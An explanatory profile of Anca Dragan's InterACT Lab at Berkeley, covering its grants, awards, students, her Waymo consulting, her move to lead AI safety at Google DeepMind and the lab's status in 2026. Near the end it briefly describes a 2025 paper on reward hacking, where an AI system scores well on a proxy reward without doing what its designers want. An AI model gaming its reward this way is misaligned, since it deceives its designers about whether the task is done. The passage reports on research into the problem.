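This probably explains why Open Philanthropy divided its 2025 support. It gave $59,400 to BERI in January and $775,000 to the university in February, so about 7% went through the charity. The February gift is the lab's most recent grant on record. Dragan was on leave at Google DeepMind by then. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* describes that gift in a few sentences, without the research plan, time commitments or term that it published in 2017, so the public cannot tell how many students the gift supports or for how long.

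### Awards

Most of the awards went to Dragan personally, but two probably also helped pay for research. She received an Okawa Foundation award in 2017 and a Sloan Fellowship in 2018, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Congratulations to Anca Dragan on Her Achievements this Year* (2018), which does not give an amount or a project for either. Sloan Fellowships come with research money. The Okawa award appears to have been a research grant, because Pourbahrami's *Professor Ames Receives 2017 Okawa Foundation Research Grant* describes a Caltech engineer's award from the same year as a grant honoring top young researchers in information and telecommunications.

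In 2017, MIT Technology Review named Dragan one of its 35 Innovators Under 35. The magazine cited her work on turning complicated human behavior into simple mathematical models that robots can use, and called self-driving cars a pressing application.

Dragan's most prestigious award was the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honor for early-career researchers. The White House announced it on July 2, 2019, and the UC Office of the President's *Five RGPO Grantees Earn 2019 Presidential Early Career Awards* puts the number of recipients at 315. That title dates the award to 2019, but NSF's award page lists Dragan under 2017. The citation honors her research on robots that coordinate with people, as well as her outreach and mentoring.

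Dragan discussed the award in *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, an interview with Waymo, the self-driving car company where she was then working part-time. She said it recognized an NSF-funded project on robots that understand how their actions influence people, a description that closely matches her CAREER proposal. The magazine and the government both cited her work on human-robot interaction without mentioning the off switch or reward design, although CHAI had presented her earlier awards as recognition for promoting human-compatible AI.

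The lab's papers also did well at robotics conferences. Dragan's biography on the course-listing site Coursalytics, which runs to 2018, lists four finalist places from the lab's first years but no wins:

- *SHIV*, on reducing the work of supervising a robot that learns from demonstrations (best human-robot interaction paper finalist, ICRA 2016)
- *Active Information Gathering over Human Internal State*, on cars that probe how a driver will respond (best cognitive robotics paper finalist, IROS 2016)
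- *Expressing Robot Incapability*, on robots that show people what they are failing to do (best paper finalist, HRI 2018)
- *Configuration Space Metrics* (best student paper finalist, IROS 2018)

Dragan's biography also lists honors from before the lab existed. For example, *Generating Legible Motion* was an award finalist in 2013. She received a Dan David Prize scholarship in 2014 for research at Carnegie Mellon on robots that collaborate with people.

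## How did the lab grow, and what has happened since Dragan went to Google DeepMind?

Several of the lab's first researchers were already at Berkeley when Dragan arrived in 2015. Dorsa Sadigh had started her doctorate in 2012, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fisac had started theirs in 2013. They also worked with other professors, and shared supervision remained common as Dragan took on her own students.

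### Students and shared advising

CHAI lists Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as Hadfield-Menell's advisers. He finished in 2020 and moved to MIT. He is now an associate professor there and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. His group studies how AI systems work internally, how they learn from human feedback, and how to oversee them.

Fisac was less closely connected to the lab. He worked on collision avoidance and on systems with several agents, and CHAI says Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths guided his research on the assistance game. Earlier solutions to the game had treated the person and the robot as perfectly rational and able to agree on a strategy beforehand. Fisac and his colleagues modeled a person who tries to teach the robot but makes mistakes, and a robot that takes both the teaching and the mistakes into account.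 He finished in 2018, worked at Waymo and then became a professor at Princeton.

Sadigh wrote the first papers on the driving planner with Dragan, but CHAI doesn't name her adviser. She also worked on learning a reward function by asking people which of two options they prefer. In her 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said this approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. Sadigh's project was an early example, though other researchers were also learning from comparisons. Sadigh is now an associate professor at Stanford and described her current research on general-purpose robot control in the abstract for her talk *Early Career Spotlight*.

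Dragan was Andreea Bobu's only listed adviser from 2017 to 2023. Bobu's thesis was titled *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, and she worked at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute before joining MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department in fall 2024. Andrea Bajcsy, her co-author on the robot-arm study of misunderstood pushes, now publishes with the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon. One of Bajcsy's 2025 papers deals with robots that influence people over long interactions, an effect that InterACT's short driving experiments could not test.

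In a biography written after she joined Google DeepMind, Dragan said she was proudest of her former students. She listed their faculty posts at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and their industry jobs at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon posts are almost certainly Sadigh's and Bajcsy's, so Dragan seems to count both as her students, though this doesn't establish whether she was their formal adviser.

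| Person | Time at Berkeley | Connection to Dragan | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Co-author; formal advising unclear | Stanford |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Doctoral student, shared with Abbeel and Russell | MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2018 | Project guidance, with Griffiths | Waymo, then Princeton |
| Andreea Bobu | 2017–2023 | Doctoral student | Boston Dynamics AI Institute, then MIT |
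| Andrea Bajcsy | Dates unclear | Co-author; formal advising unclear | Carnegie Mellon |
| Lawrence Chan | Dates unclear | Doctoral student, shared with Russell | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Micah Carroll | From 2020 | Doctoral student, shared with Russell | Unclear |
| Jessy Lin | 2020–2026 | Doctoral student, shared with Dan Klein | Unclear |
| Erdem Biyik | 2022–2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, shared with Russell | University of Southern California |

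Of the five doctoral students in the table with Dragan as a confirmed adviser, all but Bobu also had a second adviser. Co-advising may be less common in the lab as a whole, because several of these names come from CHAI's list, which favors people who also worked with Russell. Still, a student could belong to Dragan's lab, CHAI and another professor's group at once, and each group could reasonably claim the student's papers.

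The later students worked less on robots. Carroll studied how social media and other recommendation systems affect their users, and how people and AI systems can collaborate. Chan's interests included interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its output. Lin worked on language and interactive systems. Biyik, who came from Stanford, where Sadigh was his doctoral adviser, continued the research on robots that learn from human feedback.

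Undergraduates and students from other groups also took part. As an undergraduate, Steven Wang worked with Dragan and Fisac on predicting people's movements and tracking how reliable those predictions were. He later joined CHAI as an engineer and worked on extensions to inverse reward design. Vael Gates, a student of Griffiths, worked with Dragan to study how people balance the conflicting preferences of several others. They wanted to find out what people consider fair, so that it could serve as a standard for future AI systems.

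The lab has no reliable public headcount for any date. Counting co-authors would greatly overstate its size, and counting only students advised solely by Dragan would leave out Hadfield-Menell, who led much of its early alignment research.

Dragan became an associate professor sometime after July 2019, when Waymo still called her an assistant professor. She had the title by the time she wrote her Google DeepMind biography. U.S. universities usually decide on tenure after six or seven years, which would put the promotion around 2021 or 2022.

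### Part-time work at Waymo

Waymo called Dragan at Berkeley, and she replied that she already had a full-time job but might be able to consult part-time, as she recalled in a 2019 interview with the company. Meeting its behavior and research teams persuaded her. She probably started around 2018, because she later wrote, while on leave from Berkeley, that she had consulted for Waymo for the past six years.

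Her title was Staff Research Scientist, and she advised the team responsible for prediction and planning, according to an undated Robotic Art biography. The lab's driving planner also had a prediction part and a planning part.

In the interview, Dragan said she joined Waymo because its cars already detected objects well enough that the remaining problems included how a car negotiates with other drivers. Her research, she said, was of little use to a company whose cars still struggled with detection. She also said the lab's cars had to probe other drivers because courteous, aggressive and inattentive people often drive alike when going straight, so watching them reveals little about their style.

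One of the projects that interested Dragan most at Waymo was making simulated road users more realistic. Waymo tests new software by replaying recorded drives. If the new software makes the car merge a second earlier than it did on the road, the recorded driver behind it won't react and may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. The simulator therefore needs road users who react to the car, which requires the kind of response model the lab had been building.

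Dragan also said she had thought that generating a car's behavior was the difficult part, but found at Waymo that testing and simulation were difficult too.

The interview shows that Dragan saw Waymo's problems as a continuation of her research at Berkeley, but it does not establish that Waymo's cars used any algorithm from the lab. Waymo published the interview on its own blog, along with an invitation to apply for jobs, so Dragan's praise for the company's technology and attention to safety is not independent evidence of either.

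### The move to Google DeepMind

Dragan announced her move in the talk about human feedback, dated December 9, 2023. She said that after eight years at Berkeley, and with AI becoming more capable, it was time to contribute to alignment in industry as well. She was "taking a leave" to become Google DeepMind's director for AI safety and alignment. She would stay in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the company was expanding its safety staff.

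She then talked about a problem the lab was working on. To learn a reward function from someone's choices, an AI system needs a model of how people choose. A common one assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In its simplest form, if option A is worth d more than option B, the probability that someone picks A is

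P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose d is 4.6. The model predicts that the person will choose A 99% of the time. If the person is more careful and chooses A 99.9% of the time, a system that relies on the model will estimate d to be 6.9. The model's prediction was off by less than one percentage point, but the estimated difference is 50% too large. When the two options are equally good, a prediction error of the same size changes the estimate by only about 0.04.

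Dragan said this model of people was "completely wrong", though it could be useful, and that the lab had evidence that wrong models lead to poor reward functions. Its theoretical work showed that even a tiny error in the wrong place could have catastrophic effects. The lab had also found that a better model of people guarantees a better estimate of what they want if the probability of a person's behavior is log-concave in the reward function's parameters, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward as those parameters change. Dragan thought this condition was probably not quite true of real people, but she concluded that better models of human behavior would probably help, and hoped to use large AI models to build them.

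Google DeepMind announced its AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024. The organization combined existing safety teams with new ones, including one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that can do any task a person can. In *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment*, a TechCrunch article, Wiggers (2024) reported that Dragan would split her time between the company and Berkeley. He suggested that a subject as serious as AGI safety might need a director's full attention. He also thought her consulting for Waymo might draw disapproval because of its cars' recent driving record.

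Dragan told Wiggers that her research at Berkeley and at Google DeepMind was related and complementary. Her lab had worked on value alignment "in anticipation of advancing AI capabilities", and her doctorate had been about robots that infer people's goals and reveal their own. She believed that Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, had hired her partly for that experience and partly for her view that working on present-day harms and on catastrophic risks can go together.

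The lab's record supports Dragan's point that the subject matter of her two jobs overlaps. But her answer did not address how to find enough time for both, and research students may need regular supervision even if their topics are close to their professor's other work.

Dragan announced her leave more than two months before Wiggers's article appeared, although his report might suggest that she first divided her time and went on leave later. Both accounts could be true if the leave freed her from her normal university duties while she continued to supervise the lab. In her later biography, she wrote both that she was on leave and "I run the InterACT Lab". Her leave probably began between December 2023 and February 2024, but its official start and end dates are not public.

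### The lab in late 2026

The best evidence that Dragan has continued to supervise students is Lin's dissertation, *Collaborative Language Agents*. The list *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), which covers roughly the first half of the year at Berkeley, gives Klein and Dragan as Lin's advisers. But Lin started in 2020, so Dragan may have been helping an existing student finish. None of the other 47 dissertations on the list has her as an adviser.

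BAIR's showcase of its 2026 graduates does not include any of Dragan's students either, but it is incomplete, since it omits Lin. The low number of graduates may partly reflect when her students started. Doctorates often take five or six years, so a pause in admissions in 2024 would hardly affect the number of graduates until about 2029.

It is unclear whether the lab is accepting new doctoral students. CHAI lists six who started between fall 2023 and fall 2025, none with Dragan as an adviser. Three are listed without an adviser, though, and the list would not include a student who worked only in Dragan's lab. The Open Philanthropy gift of February 2025 suggests that the lab expected to continue its research, but the money could have been for existing students.

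Dragan has also kept publishing with researchers at Berkeley. dblp's *Anca D. Dragan*, a bibliography, includes these papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference:

- *Context Steering*, with Jerry Zhi-Yang He and others, on adapting a model's output to a user
- *Q-SFT*, with Joey Hong and Sergey Levine, on a form of reinforcement learning for language models
- *Correlated Proxies*, with Cassidy Laidlaw and Shivam Singhal, on reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a proxy reward without doing what its designers want

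The third is closest to the lab's earlier work on reward functions that leave something out. These were probably university projects, but the bibliography does not show which of them were the lab's. Levine has his own group, and CHAI lists Laidlaw among its students without naming an adviser. Conference papers also appear months after the research, so papers from 2025 may describe work that began before Dragan's leave.

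Dragan's full publication record is an even less reliable guide to the lab's output. The CSAuthors bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* lists at least 180 papers from 2011 to 2024. They include *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for examining Google's Gemma models, and *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Both came from Google DeepMind and should not count as the Berkeley lab's work.

Dragan was still at Google DeepMind in July 2025, when she gave an invited talk, *What to optimize for*, at ICML, another machine learning conference. In the abstract, she said that working out what an AI system should optimize is a harder problem than getting it to optimize well. She said her lab's research on that problem was now useful in making Google's Gemini models helpful and safe.

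In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several senior Google researchers left at the same time to start a company. The article does not mention Dragan, and there seems to be no public report that she has left, changed jobs or returned to Berkeley full-time. FAR.AI's profile still lists her at both Berkeley and Google DeepMind, but it is undated and may be older than the reorganization.
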